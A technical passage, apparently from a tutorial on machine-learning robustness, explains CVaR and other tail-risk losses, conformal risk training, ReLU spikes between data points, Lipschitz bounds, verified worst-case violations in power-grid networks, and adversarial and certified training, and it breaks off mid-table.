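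The rare examples rule out every wrong rule once they include at least one non-face without eyes, one without a nose, and so on. The chance that k rare examples fail to do this is at most 4 × (7/8)ᵏ, which is below 5% at k = 33. A dataset of 6,600 contains 33 rare examples on average if they make up 0.5% of the data. A standard calculation that considers the same 16 rules but ignores the gap would require about 570 rare examples for an error rate of 1%.

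The classifier has to classify the rare training examples correctly, which a low average error rate doesn't ensure. This is Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's main argument for minimizing the maximum loss. The theorem also assumes that some classifier makes no errors, so it doesn't cover mislabelled data.

The assumption that there is a gap between ε and c is the one most likely to fail for a large neural network. Such a network can memorize a few rare photographs without learning what they have in common, so H₁ contains networks with almost any error rate on new rare cases. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds, ERM fitted all or nearly all of the 56 examples of the rarest group, but did far worse on the worst group of new photographs than Group DRO with tuned regularization. So a network can fit the 56 examples without learning much of what they could teach it about the rare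 case.

### What CVaR promises groups that nobody has named

A developer may not know which groups a network serves badly, or may not have group labels. CVaR still protects any group whose share of the population is at least α, because that group's average loss can't exceed the CVaR.

If p is smaller than α, the adversary can make the group at most 1/α times as frequent, which gives it a total weight of p/α. The remaining weight goes to other people. If no loss is negative, their contribution is at least zero, so CVaR is at least p/α times the group's average loss. Together, the two cases give

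$$\text{average loss of the group}\;\le\;\max\left\{1,\frac{\alpha}{p}\right\}\times\text{CVaR}_\alpha .$$

For example, if the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.4, a group that makes up 1% of the data can have an average loss of up to 2, which it reaches if all other data points have zero loss. For a group that makes up 1 in 100,000 data points, the limit is 5,000 times the CVaR, which is too high to protect the group.

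This is the population's CVaR, which the developer has to estimate from the dataset. With a million examples, K = 100 and a training CVaR of 0.01 at α = 0.01, the bound by Mhammedi and colleagues gives a population CVaR of at most 0.088. Every group that makes up at least 1% of the population then has an average loss of at most 0.088, again averaged over the networks that training may produce. Lowering α extends the bound to smaller groups but leaves fewer tail examples for estimating the CVaR.

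Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use the chi-square loss for the same purpose. They were concerned with services such as speech recognition, where the company often doesn't know which users have a minority accent. In their version, the adversary may choose any weights within a fixed chi-square distance (the radius) of the original distribution. They prove that a radius of (1/p − 1)² is enough to protect a minority with share p.

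A smaller radius of 1/p − 1 is enough. To put all the weight on the group, the adversary makes its members 1/p times as frequent and removes all other examples. No weight exceeds 1/p, so the average squared weight is at most 1/p and the chi-square divergence is at most 1/p − 1. The same argument applies to every reweighting that CVaR allows at α = p, so CVaR is never higher than the chi-square loss with this radius. For the ten losses from earlier sections and p = 0.2, CVaR is 2.9, the chi-square loss with a radius of 4 is 3.13, and with a radius of 16 it equals the maximum loss of 4.0. CVaR therefore gives a tighter guarantee for groups of a known minimum size.

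### Groups that shrink between training rounds

The network itself can also worsen the dataset's coverage of rare cases. Hashimoto and colleagues consider a company that regularly retrains its model on data from current users. People who get bad results are more likely to leave, so the next dataset contains fewer examples like theirs and the next model serves them worse.

In a simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and gained 1,000 new users per round. The share of each group that left equaled the model's error rate on that group. ERM was accurate for both groups at first. Small random differences then made one group slightly larger, and training began to favor it. After 500 rounds, there was almost no data from the other group.

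A group with 1,000 new users per round settles at 1,000 divided by its error rate, which gives 50,000 users at an error rate of 2% and 2,500 at 40%. The second group then makes up 4.8% of the data, although both groups attract new users at the same rate. If its share fell to zero, no training method could protect it.

A tail loss can stop this process early. Hashimoto and colleagues consider a model that predicts one number for two groups, whose true values are −1 and 1. When the groups are the same size, ERM predicts 0, which is equally wrong for both. Once one group becomes larger, the ERM prediction moves towards it, and under their assumptions about how users leave, the imbalance keeps growing. CVaR at α = 0.5 keeps the prediction at 0 as long as the smaller group makes up at least 25% of the total, because the adversary can still give both groups equal weight. Hashimoto and colleagues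 also tested their chi-square method on a text autocomplete system with paid online workers, and minority users were more satisfied with it than with ERM.

### Collecting, simulating and reweighting rare cases

The most reliable way to improve coverage is to look for the missing cases. If 1 in 100,000 photographs shows a watermelon, collecting 33 such photographs at random would take 3.3 million photographs. A developer who knows that watermelons are a problem can take 33 in an afternoon. Targeted collection works only if somebody can name or recognize the case, for example from complaints, accident reports or a search for inputs on which several networks disagree. The collected examples must also resemble the ones that occur in use, so photographs of one watermelon on one table wouldn't be enough.

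Adding rare cases to the dataset changes what CVaR measures. If the developer adds 1,000 examples of a case to 99,000 ordinary ones, the case makes up 1% of the dataset, so CVaR at α = 0.01 is an upper bound on its average loss. But this CVaR differs from that of the population, where the case may be a thousand times rarer.

Importance sampling draws rare cases more often than they normally occur and corrects for this by dividing the weight of each by the same factor. Suppose a simulator normally produces a case once in 100,000 runs, and a developer changes it to produce the case in 1% of runs. Then 100,000 runs contain about 1,000 examples, each with a weight of 0.001. The standard error of an estimate of the case's frequency falls from about 100% of the true value to about 3%.

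The method assumes that the developer can produce new rare cases and knows how much more frequent they have become. Reweighting a fixed dataset doesn't produce new cases. ADA-CVaR, for example, draws difficult examples more often, but only from those already in the dataset.

Simulation can produce as many correctly labeled rare cases as the developer wants, but this relies on the simulator including those cases and representing them accurately. A driving simulator that doesn't model fallen trees will never produce one, no matter how many times the developer runs it. If its fallen trees all look alike, the network may learn to recognize those and miss real ones. A low CVaR on simulated data therefore shows only that the network does well on the simulator's cases, and the developer needs real examples to check whether the result carries over.

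### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate losses beyond the largest ones in the dataset. For many distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which determines how slowly the tail fades. If a share s·α of the losses exceeds u, and ξ is below 1 but not zero, the CVaR is approximately

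$$u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right).$$

Suppose we have 10,000 losses and want the CVaR at α = 0.001. The direct estimate averages the ten largest. If we instead use extreme value theory with a threshold u that 1% of the losses exceed, we estimate σ and ξ from 100 losses, and s is 10. The result depends heavily on ξ. The CVaR is u + 8.0σ at ξ = 0.4 and falls to u + 3.3σ as ξ approaches zero.

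Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, turned this estimate into a training loss for neural networks. Each update has four parts:

1. Compute the losses of the current network on simulated data.
2. Choose u with a series of statistical tests of whether the losses above it fit the generalized Pareto distribution.
3. Calculate σ and ξ from the mean and variance of the excesses.
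4. Put them into the formula and follow its gradient, keeping u fixed.

If no threshold passes the tests, the method uses the ordinary CVaR of the sample. An earlier version had to recalculate the loss after changing each of the network's weights separately, which was impractical for large networks.

The method was tested on a trading problem in which a seller has promised to pay the amount by which a share price exceeds 140 after 63 trading days. The price starts at 100 and occasionally jumps, usually upwards. The network buys and sells the share each day to offset the payment, and training minimizes the CVaR of the remaining loss at α = 0.001.

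Over four training runs, validation CVaR fell faster and varied less between runs with the extreme-value loss than with ordinary CVaR. The difference was clearest in the first 15 passes over the data. After about 20 passes, the two methods had similar validation CVaRs.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin then compared the trained networks on 100,000 new price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the largest payments.

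| Loss | All paths, ordinary CVaR | All paths, extreme-value | Extreme paths, ordinary CVaR | Extreme paths, extreme-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme-value network did much better on the extreme paths, and this advantage remained as the number of training paths varied from 50,000 to 400,000. Its overall tail risk was not necessarily lower, however. The paths with the largest payments make up 0.1% of all paths, so their mean loss is only a lower bound on the CVaR at α = 0.001. If the two networks have similar CVaRs, many of the extreme-value network's worst losses must be on other paths.

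The method assumes that the largest losses continue the pattern of the moderately large ones. This is plausible when one process produces both, as in this simulation, where the training data already included price jumps. The assumption fails when a missing case has a different cause. If a face detector's training data contained no watermelons, its losses on difficult faces can't be used to predict its loss on a watermelon. Even if the estimated CVaR were correct, its gradient would come only from the photographs in the dataset, so the network would not learn what a watermelon looks like.

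## Why a low loss on every data point does not bound the error at other inputs

Consider a network that recommends how much each power station on a grid should produce, given the electricity demand in each town. A developer might want to make any of three claims about it:

1. The loss is low on every demand pattern in the training set.
2. The tail loss is low under the distribution that future demand patterns come from.
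3. The loss is low for every demand pattern in the input domain, for example every combination in which each town uses between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

The developer can check the claim about the training set by running the network on that set. Extending the claim to future patterns requires a statistical argument, such as the generalization bounds in the previous section or a test on fresh data, and the assumption that future patterns come from the same source. Extending it to the whole domain requires either a limit on how fast the error can change between data points or a calculation that covers all the inputs at once.

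### How often the loss exceeds the CVaR

The loss exceeds the VaR with probability at most α, and the CVaR is never below the VaR, so the loss on a new input exceeds the CVaR of the distribution with probability at most α. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) notes that this holds for any loss function and any distribution. In the ten-loss example, the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2.9, and only one of the ten losses is higher.

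Engineers use this rule to enforce safety limits. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) explains that if a positive loss means a robot has broken a limit, then a CVaR of zero or less at α = 0.05 means the robot respects the limit with at least 95% probability.

The rule limits how often a high loss occurs, but not how high it can be. If losses can't be negative, the previous section's bound for small groups also applies to the cases with a loss above some level s. When s is above the CVaR, the probability of such a case is at most α × CVaR/s. With a CVaR of 0.4 at α = 0.05, a loss above 40 has a probability of at most 0.0005, which still allows 500 such losses in a million inputs. The bound never reaches zero, however large s is.

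As α shrinks to zero, CVaR approaches what *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) calls the essential supremum, the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability zero. If the loss is continuous and every part of the domain has nonzero probability, this is the true maximum. But finite data alone is not enough to estimate it, because a small enough tail contains no examples from the dataset.

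### Conformal risk training

Conformal risk control uses held-out data to guarantee a limit on the expected loss for new examples. The developer gives a trained network an adjustable setting, λ, that makes its decisions more or less cautious. The method then picks the least cautious setting that keeps the average loss on the held-out calibration examples, plus a small correction, below a chosen ceiling. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from expected loss to CVaR.

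Let L₁(λ) to L_N(λ) be the losses on N calibration examples, B(λ) an upper bound on any loss, t a threshold and C the ceiling. The developer looks for the largest λ that satisfies

$$t+\frac{1}{\alpha(N+1)}\left(\max(B(\lambda)-t,0)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(L_i(\lambda)-t,0)\right)\le C .$$

This is the CVaR threshold formula with one imaginary example added. The imaginary example has the highest possible loss and stands in for the new example, whose loss the developer doesn't know yet. With 999 calibration examples, B = 10 and t = 0, it adds 0.2 to the left-hand side at α = 0.05 and 10 at α = 0.001. A small tail therefore requires a large calibration set here too.

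The CVaR of the loss on the new example is then at most C, under these conditions:

- The calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition.
- Each loss either never falls or never rises as λ increases.
- No loss can exceed B(λ).
- The developer chooses t without using the calibration data.
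- The most cautious setting meets the ceiling.

The network can be arbitrarily bad, in which case the method picks a very cautious λ. Conformal risk training tries to avoid this by including the choice of λ in training. Each step splits a mini-batch in two, uses one half to choose λ and computes the training loss on the other half with that λ. The gradient accounts for how a change in the network would change λ. After training, the developer chooses the final λ with fresh calibration data. This step provides the guarantee, while the training makes the network more useful under the same limit on risk.

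Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a battery that buys and sells electricity. A network forecasts prices for 24 hours, an optimizer plans the trades, and a factor λ scales the plan down, with no trading at λ = 0. They set limits on the CVaR of the financial loss at α = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and the measured CVaR stayed within them on average. Conformal risk training improved the average result, which combines profit with battery wear and flexibility, by 7% to 23% compared with adjusting λ for the original network.

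However, they set B(λ) to 100λ because no loss in their training and validation data had exceeded that value. A future price jump could produce a larger loss, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

A second test limited the average share of polyp pixels that a network missed in images of the gut. With the limit at 1%, the original network wrongly flagged up to 80% of healthy pixels. Conformal risk training reduced the false positive rate by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the limit.

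Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over inputs. A related method produces intervals that contain the right answer for 90% of patients, but they could contain it for everyone in some groups and no one in others. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) discusses proofs that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee 90% for each specific input unless its intervals are infinitely long on average. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes recent methods that aim for guarantees stronger than the average one but weaker than one for each input.

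### A spike between two data points

No loss that depends only on a network's outputs at the data points can bound the network's error at other inputs. To prove this, we take any network f and add a narrow spike that misses all the data.

Suppose f has one input, and two neighbouring data points are at 0.3 and 0.4. We build the spike from three rectified linear units (ReLUs), the standard building blocks of many networks. A ReLU outputs max(z, 0) for an input z. He, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements*, give a general formula for such functions. For a spike of height H and half-width w centred at c, it becomes

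$$s(x)=\frac{H}{w}\Big[\text{ReLU}(x-c+w)-2\,\text{ReLU}(x-c)+\text{ReLU}(x-c-w)\Big].$$

With c = 0.35, w = 0.01 and H = 5, the spike is zero up to x = 0.34, where the first unit switches on. The output then rises with a slope of 500 and reaches 5 at x = 0.35. There the second unit reverses the slope, and the output falls back to zero at x = 0.36, where the third unit switches on and keeps it at zero.

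The network f + s has three more units than f and gives the same output at every data point:

$$f(x_i)+s(x_i)=f(x_i)\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n .$$

The two networks therefore have the same average loss, maximum loss, tilted loss and group losses, and the same CVaR at every α. But if f is exactly right at 0.35, f + s is wrong by 5 there, and we can make H as large as we like. Training might not remove the spike either, because if f fits every data point exactly under squared loss, the gradient is zero with or without the spike.

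With two or more inputs, a network needs at least two hidden layers to produce an isolated spike. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, use a construction that works for any number of inputs d. In a simplified version, we make one spike of height 1 for each input, add them up, subtract d − 1 and apply another ReLU:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(s_1(x_1)+\dots+s_d(x_d)-(d-1)\big).$$

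The result is positive only inside a small cube, where all d spikes are positive. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, this takes 2,353 units, three for each pixel and one for the second layer.

The true function could also include the spike. If it is either f or f + s, the data can't be used to tell which, so any learning method will be wrong by at least H/2 in one of the two cases. Berner and colleagues use this idea to prove that the number of examples needed for a small error at every input can grow exponentially with the number of input variables. If the true function is itself a network with 15 input variables, seven layers of up to 45 units and weights of at most 2, guaranteeing an error within 1/1024 everywhere would take about 10¹⁶⁰ examples.

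Choosing each example based on the earlier ones doesn't avoid this limit. The number of examples needed for a low average squared error grows only polynomially. But the theorem is about the hardest function in a large class, so a developer who knows more about the correct function may need far fewer examples.

### Does training avoid spikes?

One could object that ordinary training favours smooth functions without such spikes. Khromov and Singh (2023) provide some evidence for this in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. They trained a small classifier with two inputs and measured how steeply its output changed. The steepest slope was 136 among the training points and 144 among a million points spread over the whole domain.

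They also tested a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They blended the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes to get inputs between data points. The slopes at these inputs were typically less than twice as steep as at the original images.

Passing these tests makes large, wide spikes unlikely, but the tests also rely on samples and can miss narrow spikes. With ten inputs, a spike of half-width 0.01 fills about one part in 10¹⁷ of the unit cube, so a million random points would almost certainly miss it.

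Training can also produce a fragile network even when there is a robust one that classifies the same data correctly. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and data that form separate clusters. In this setting, gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, leads to a network that classifies new examples well but changes its answer after very small changes to the input.

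Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, show that replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version makes the trained network robust in a similar setting. So the preference for smooth functions depends on the data and the architecture, and a developer can't assume it.

A smooth network can also be wrong because the correct function is not smooth. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 random points from a wavy function of one input. Its largest error was 0.19, 68 times its average error of 0.0028. In another 8,640 training runs, they used other networks as the correct functions, and the largest errors were again well above the average ones. In one example they examined closely, the cause was spikes in the correct function that fell between the data points.

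### How much data would cover the domain

To rule out high spikes, we need a limit on how fast the error changes. Let e(x) be the size of the error at input x and M the largest error on the training set. Suppose e changes by at most K per unit of distance, and every input in the domain is within a distance r of a data point. If xᵢ is the data point nearest to x, then

$$e(x)\;\le\;e(x_i)+K\,\lVert x-x_i\rVert\;\le\;M+K r .$$

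In the spike example, K is 500 if the error of f is constant. The midpoint between the two data points is 0.05 from each, so the bound allows the error there to be up to 25 higher than on the training set. With K = 1, it could be at most 0.05 higher.

CVaR training helps only indirectly, because the bound depends on the maximum loss. When αn is at least 1 and no loss is negative, the largest training loss can be up to αn times the CVaR. With 100,000 examples and α = 0.05, that is 5,000 times the CVaR.

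The number of data points is the bigger problem. Suppose the domain is a unit cube, r is 0.05, and we measure distance by the largest difference in any single input. Each data point then covers a cube with sides of 0.1, so we need at least 10ᵈ points for d inputs:

| Number of inputs | Data points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion |
| 99 | 10⁹⁹ |

These figures assume a regular grid. Random placement takes more points, because the regions around them overlap and leave gaps. With straight-line distance, ten inputs need at least 4 trillion points, because a ball of radius 0.05 is smaller than the cube around it. Halving r multiplies the number of points by 2ᵈ, or 1,024 for ten inputs.

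Real inputs often occupy only a small part of the cube. Most combinations of pixels look like noise, for example, so covering all realistic photographs might take far fewer points than covering the whole cube. But the bound then applies only to inputs close to the data. To rely on it, a developer would have to measure each new input's distance from the nearest data point and reject inputs that are too far away.

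### Why K is hard to know

The smallest valid K is the Lipschitz constant of the error, which is at most the Lipschitz constant of the network plus that of the correct function. For many tasks, nobody knows how fast the correct answer can change. If the correct answer jumps, as it does at the border between two classes, no finite K exists.

The network's formula is known, but its Lipschitz constant is hard to calculate. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that finding it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no known method is fast for all large networks. With three layers, even estimating it within a fixed factor is NP-hard, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) extends these results to the simpler case of networks restricted to convex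 functions.

Developers therefore estimate the network's Lipschitz constant. The steepest slope at a sample of inputs gives a lower bound. For an upper bound, they can calculate the most that each layer can stretch distances and multiply the results. This overestimates the constant unless every layer stretches its input as much as possible in the same direction.

For the small classifier with two inputs, Khromov and Singh got a lower bound of 136 and an upper bound of 389. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer to the slopes that matter in practice. The lower bound is therefore useful for studying networks, but the formula M + Kr needs an upper bound. Standard vision transformers have no finite upper bound over all possible inputs.

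The slopes also become steeper during training. In a network with 256 units per hidden layer, the lower bound grew by a factor of 63. Some steepness is unavoidable. If two inputs are 0.01 apart and their correct outputs differ by 1, a network that fits both must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 100.

### Violations that sampling missed

For some networks, one can calculate the largest error over the whole domain and compare it with the largest error in a sample. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, did this for networks that predict the cheapest safe generator settings for a power grid. The inputs were the demands at different points of the grid, each between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

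They drew 100,000 demand patterns, calculated the best settings for each, and used 80% of the patterns for training and the rest for testing. Each network had three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. On the test patterns, the average error was below 1% of the generators' operating range.

A safe prediction must keep every generator and power line within its limits. To find the largest violation, Venzke and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming, which optimizes over continuous quantities and yes-or-no choices together. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once all these states are fixed, the network is a linear function. With 150 ReLUs there are about 10⁴⁵ combinations, but the solver can rule out large groups without trying each combination. On average, preparing the problem took 3.4 minutes on a laptop, and solving it took another 1.4.

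The table compares the largest violation among all 100,000 patterns with the calculated maximum, in megawatts. Each figure is an average over five networks. A bus is a connection point in the grid.

| Grid | Generators, sampled | Generators, maximum | Lines, sampled | Lines, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 39 buses | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
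| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

Sampling was almost good enough on the smallest grid, which has only three demands. Across all seven grids, the calculated maximum was on average 6.7 times as high as the sampled one. For the lines of the 118-bus grid, it was 33 times as high. The largest generator violation on that grid was 23.5% of the grid's maximum total demand.

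The true maxima could be higher still, because Venzke and colleagues saved time by fixing the state of every ReLU that was always on or always off across the dataset, which was more than half of them. A ReLU that kept the same state for all 100,000 patterns could change state at another input, and the calculation would not account for this. The zero for the lines of the 57-bus grid may therefore be too low.

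Venzke and colleagues trained their networks on the mean squared error, not CVaR. Training on a tail loss might have reduced the sampled violations, and perhaps the maxima too, so the table doesn't show how large the gap would be after CVaR training. But a tail loss also uses only the network's outputs at the sampled patterns, so a low value would not have revealed the much larger violations elsewhere. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, found no generator power violation in 5,000 tests on a 118-bus system, but the verified bound on the violation was 6.06 per unit. That bound may be well above the true maximum.

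The largest violations occurred at the edges of the domain, where random samples are rare. The 118-bus grid has 99 demands. If a violation occurs only when 20 specific demands are each within 5% of a particular end of their range, the chance that an independent random draw of all the demands meets this condition is about 1 in 10²⁶.

An operator can't ignore such a case just because it is rare when demands are sampled independently. A heatwave can push many demands towards their maximum on the same day, and an attacker could choose a harmful combination deliberately. A low CVaR under the sampling distribution gives little protection in either situation.

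Venzke and colleagues found that the problem shrinks when a network is trained on a wider range of demands than it will be used for. They took networks trained on demands from 60% to 100% and recalculated the maxima for demands from 68% to 92%. On the three grids they tested, every maximum fell to less than a fifth of its original value.

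## Training losses that cover regions of input space

A training loss can cover inputs between the data points if it depends on a whole region of inputs, such as every slightly altered version of a photograph or every demand pattern a power grid may face. Some methods search the region for inputs with high loss. The highest loss they find is a lower bound on the true maximum, because the search may have missed an input with a higher loss. Other methods calculate a verified upper bound on the loss across the region, which is often well above the true maximum.

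A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to show the difference:

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x+1)-2\,\text{ReLU}(x),\qquad -2\le x\le 2 .$$

The output is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and then falls, crossing 0 at x = 1. Suppose the output should never exceed 0, and the loss is the amount by which it does. On data points at −1 and 1, the average loss, CVaR and maximum loss are all 0, but the loss at x = 0 is 1. This is a small version of the spike in the previous section.

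### Searching for the worst input

Adversarial training replaces the loss of each example with the highest loss near it:

$$\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

Here w stands for the network's weights, δ for a change to the input and ε for the radius of the region. For images, ε usually limits the change to each pixel, for example to 8/255 of the range from black to white. The objective uses the highest loss over the allowed changes to each input but still averages over examples.

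The inner maximum has no simple formula, so developers usually search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at a random point in the region.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result is outside the region, move it back to the edge.
4. Repeat the last two steps, perhaps 20 times, and then train the network on the input found.

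In the two-ReLU example, the region within 1 of the data point at −1 runs from −2 to 0. A search that starts at −0.5 climbs to x = 0 and finds the maximum loss of 1, but one that starts at −1.5 stays there because the slope is zero, and it returns a loss of 0. Half of random starts fail like this, and when they do, the network learns nothing from the example.

### CVaR over random changes

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* attributes this to a small share of the possible changes, and proposes protecting against most changes instead of all of them. It replaces the inner maximum with a CVaR over random changes:

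$$\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\ell(x_i+\delta,\,y_i)\big],\qquad \delta\ \text{random in the region}.$$

The tail now consists of the worst changes to one example rather than the worst examples in the dataset. For the data point at −1, with all changes between −1 and 1 equally likely, the average loss is 0.25, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.9 and the maximum loss is 1.

The method learns a separate threshold t for each example, much as the truncated loss learned one for the whole dataset. At each step, it draws several random changes to every example in the batch and adjusts each example's t according to the share of that example's losses above it. It repeats this a few times with new changes, then updates the network on the losses above t.

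Finding the threshold is a convex problem for any network, unlike the search in adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The last column is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random changes.

| Training | Unchanged images | Images altered by PGD | 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
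| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| CVaR over random changes | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

The CVaR method gives the best protection against random changes with almost no loss of accuracy, but it gives almost no protection against a deliberate search for errors. Even the 47.1% for adversarial training may be too high, because a stronger search could find errors that PGD missed.

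The contrast arises because random changes rarely point in a harmful direction when there are many inputs. Suppose a classifier has a flat boundary and 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image. A random change of length ε typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by about ε/55. In 99% of cases it moves the image towards the boundary by less than 0.042ε, while an adversary can move it the full ε, about 24 times as far. So a classifier needs only a narrow margin to withstand 99% of random changes. For linear classifiers and two normally distributed classes, the paper proves that the resulting drop in accuracy shrinks as the number of inputs grows, for any α above zero, but that the drop from withstanding every change doesn't.

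The original goal counts an example as wrong only if more than a share α of its altered versions are misclassified. In *It Begins with a Boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) point out that a network can therefore misclassify the data point itself without penalty, provided it gets enough of the surrounding inputs right. They fix this by also counting every misclassified data point as an error. CVaR reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and errors fill 0.01% of the region, the CVaR is only 0.01 at α = 0.01.

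### The worst class under the worst change

A developer can combine the search for bad inputs with a min-max objective over groups. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, noticed that adversarial training widens the differences between classes. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under attack was 51%, but accuracy on the worst class was only 23.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the averages hid at least one class with an accuracy of zero. Their objective has two maximizations inside the minimization:

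$$\min_w\;\max_{k}\;\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{class }k}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(x_i+\delta,\,k),$$

where nₖ is the number of examples in class k. The method adapts Focused Online Learning to draw classes instead of single examples. It then picks an example from the class, searches for a bad change and trains on the result. The extra computation is negligible.

| How training chooses examples | Average accuracy under attack | Worst class |
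|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| Focus on single examples | 51.1% | 23.7% |
| CVaR over classes | 51.7% | 24.4% |
| Focus on classes | 50.1% | 32.0% |

Focusing on classes raised the worst class's accuracy by 8.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points, while focusing on single examples hardly helped the worst class. Every accuracy in the table was measured with an attack that searches for misclassified inputs, so a class with 32% accuracy under this attack may do worse under another.

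### Calculating a ceiling by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer. In the two-ReLU network, x lies between −2 and 2. The first unit receives x + 1, which lies between −1 and 3, so its output is between 0 and 3. The second unit receives x, so its output is between 0 and 2. The network's output is the first unit's output minus twice the second's, so it can't exceed 3 − 2 × 0 = 3.

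The true maximum is 1. The interval calculation overestimates it by combining the first unit's output at x = 2 with the second unit's output at x = 0 or below, although both units receive the same x.

Linear bound propagation avoids part of this error by bounding each unit with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

$$\lambda z\;\le\;\text{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

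for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The first unit is therefore at most 0.75(x + 2), and the second is at least λx. Together they give

$$f(x)\;\le\;1.5+(0.75-2\lambda)\,x .$$

With λ = 0, the right-hand side reaches 3 at x = 2, which is no better than the interval bound. With λ = 0.375, x drops out and the ceiling is 1.5. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, sets the slopes by a fixed rule. A slower version, α-CROWN, adjusts them to get the lowest ceiling it can. (Its α is a slope, not a tail fraction.)

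We can close the remaining gap by splitting the domain at x = 0. To the left, the second unit is off and the first unit's input is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. To the right, both units are on and the output is 1 − x, which is also at most 1. The upper bound now equals the true maximum. This procedure is called branch and bound. It always finds the exact maximum of a ReLU network eventually, but each further split can double the number of cases.

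Training can lower a ceiling because the ceiling depends on the network's weights and has a gradient. In the example, the weight v on the first unit's output is 1. For v between 0 and 2, the interval ceiling is 3v and the true maximum is v, so halving v halves both. Halving v from 1 to 0.5 also changes the output at the data point x = 1 from 0 to −1. If the correct output there is 0, this change makes the network less accurate, so developers combine the ceiling with an ordinary loss.

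For a classifier, the method bounds how far the score of the correct class could fall relative to each other class, and then calculates the loss from these worst differences. Adversarial training and this verified loss enclose the true maximum:

$$\ell_{\text{search}}\;\le\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,\,y)\;\le\;\ell_{\text{verified}} .$$

### Exact optimization during training

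Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, considered CVaR and min-max losses for power grids and found the two faults described in the previous two sections: dependence on the dataset's coverage and no guarantee between data points. Instead, the two researchers put the exact search for the worst input inside the training loop. After some ordinary training, each step works as follows:

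1. Compute the average error on the training set.
2. Use mixed-integer linear programming to find the demand pattern with the largest violation of a generator limit, and record which ReLUs are on.
3. Fix the ReLUs in these states, so that finding the largest violation becomes a linear program, which has a gradient.
4. Update the network to lower a weighted sum of the average error and the largest violation.

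The method assumes that a small change to the weights doesn't switch any ReLU on or off at the worst input. To save time, the worst-case part of the loss adjusted only the final layer's weights, which usually affected the largest violation 8 to 10 times as much as the other layers' weights did.

The networks had three hidden layers of 15 ReLUs each and were trained on 7,000 demand patterns. The table gives the exact largest generator violation in megawatts. The DC rows use a simplified linear model of the grid, and the AC rows use the full nonlinear model. The middle column is for networks trained with a penalty on violations at the data points only.

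| Grid | Ordinary training | Penalty at data points | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses, DC | 741 | 459 | 419 |
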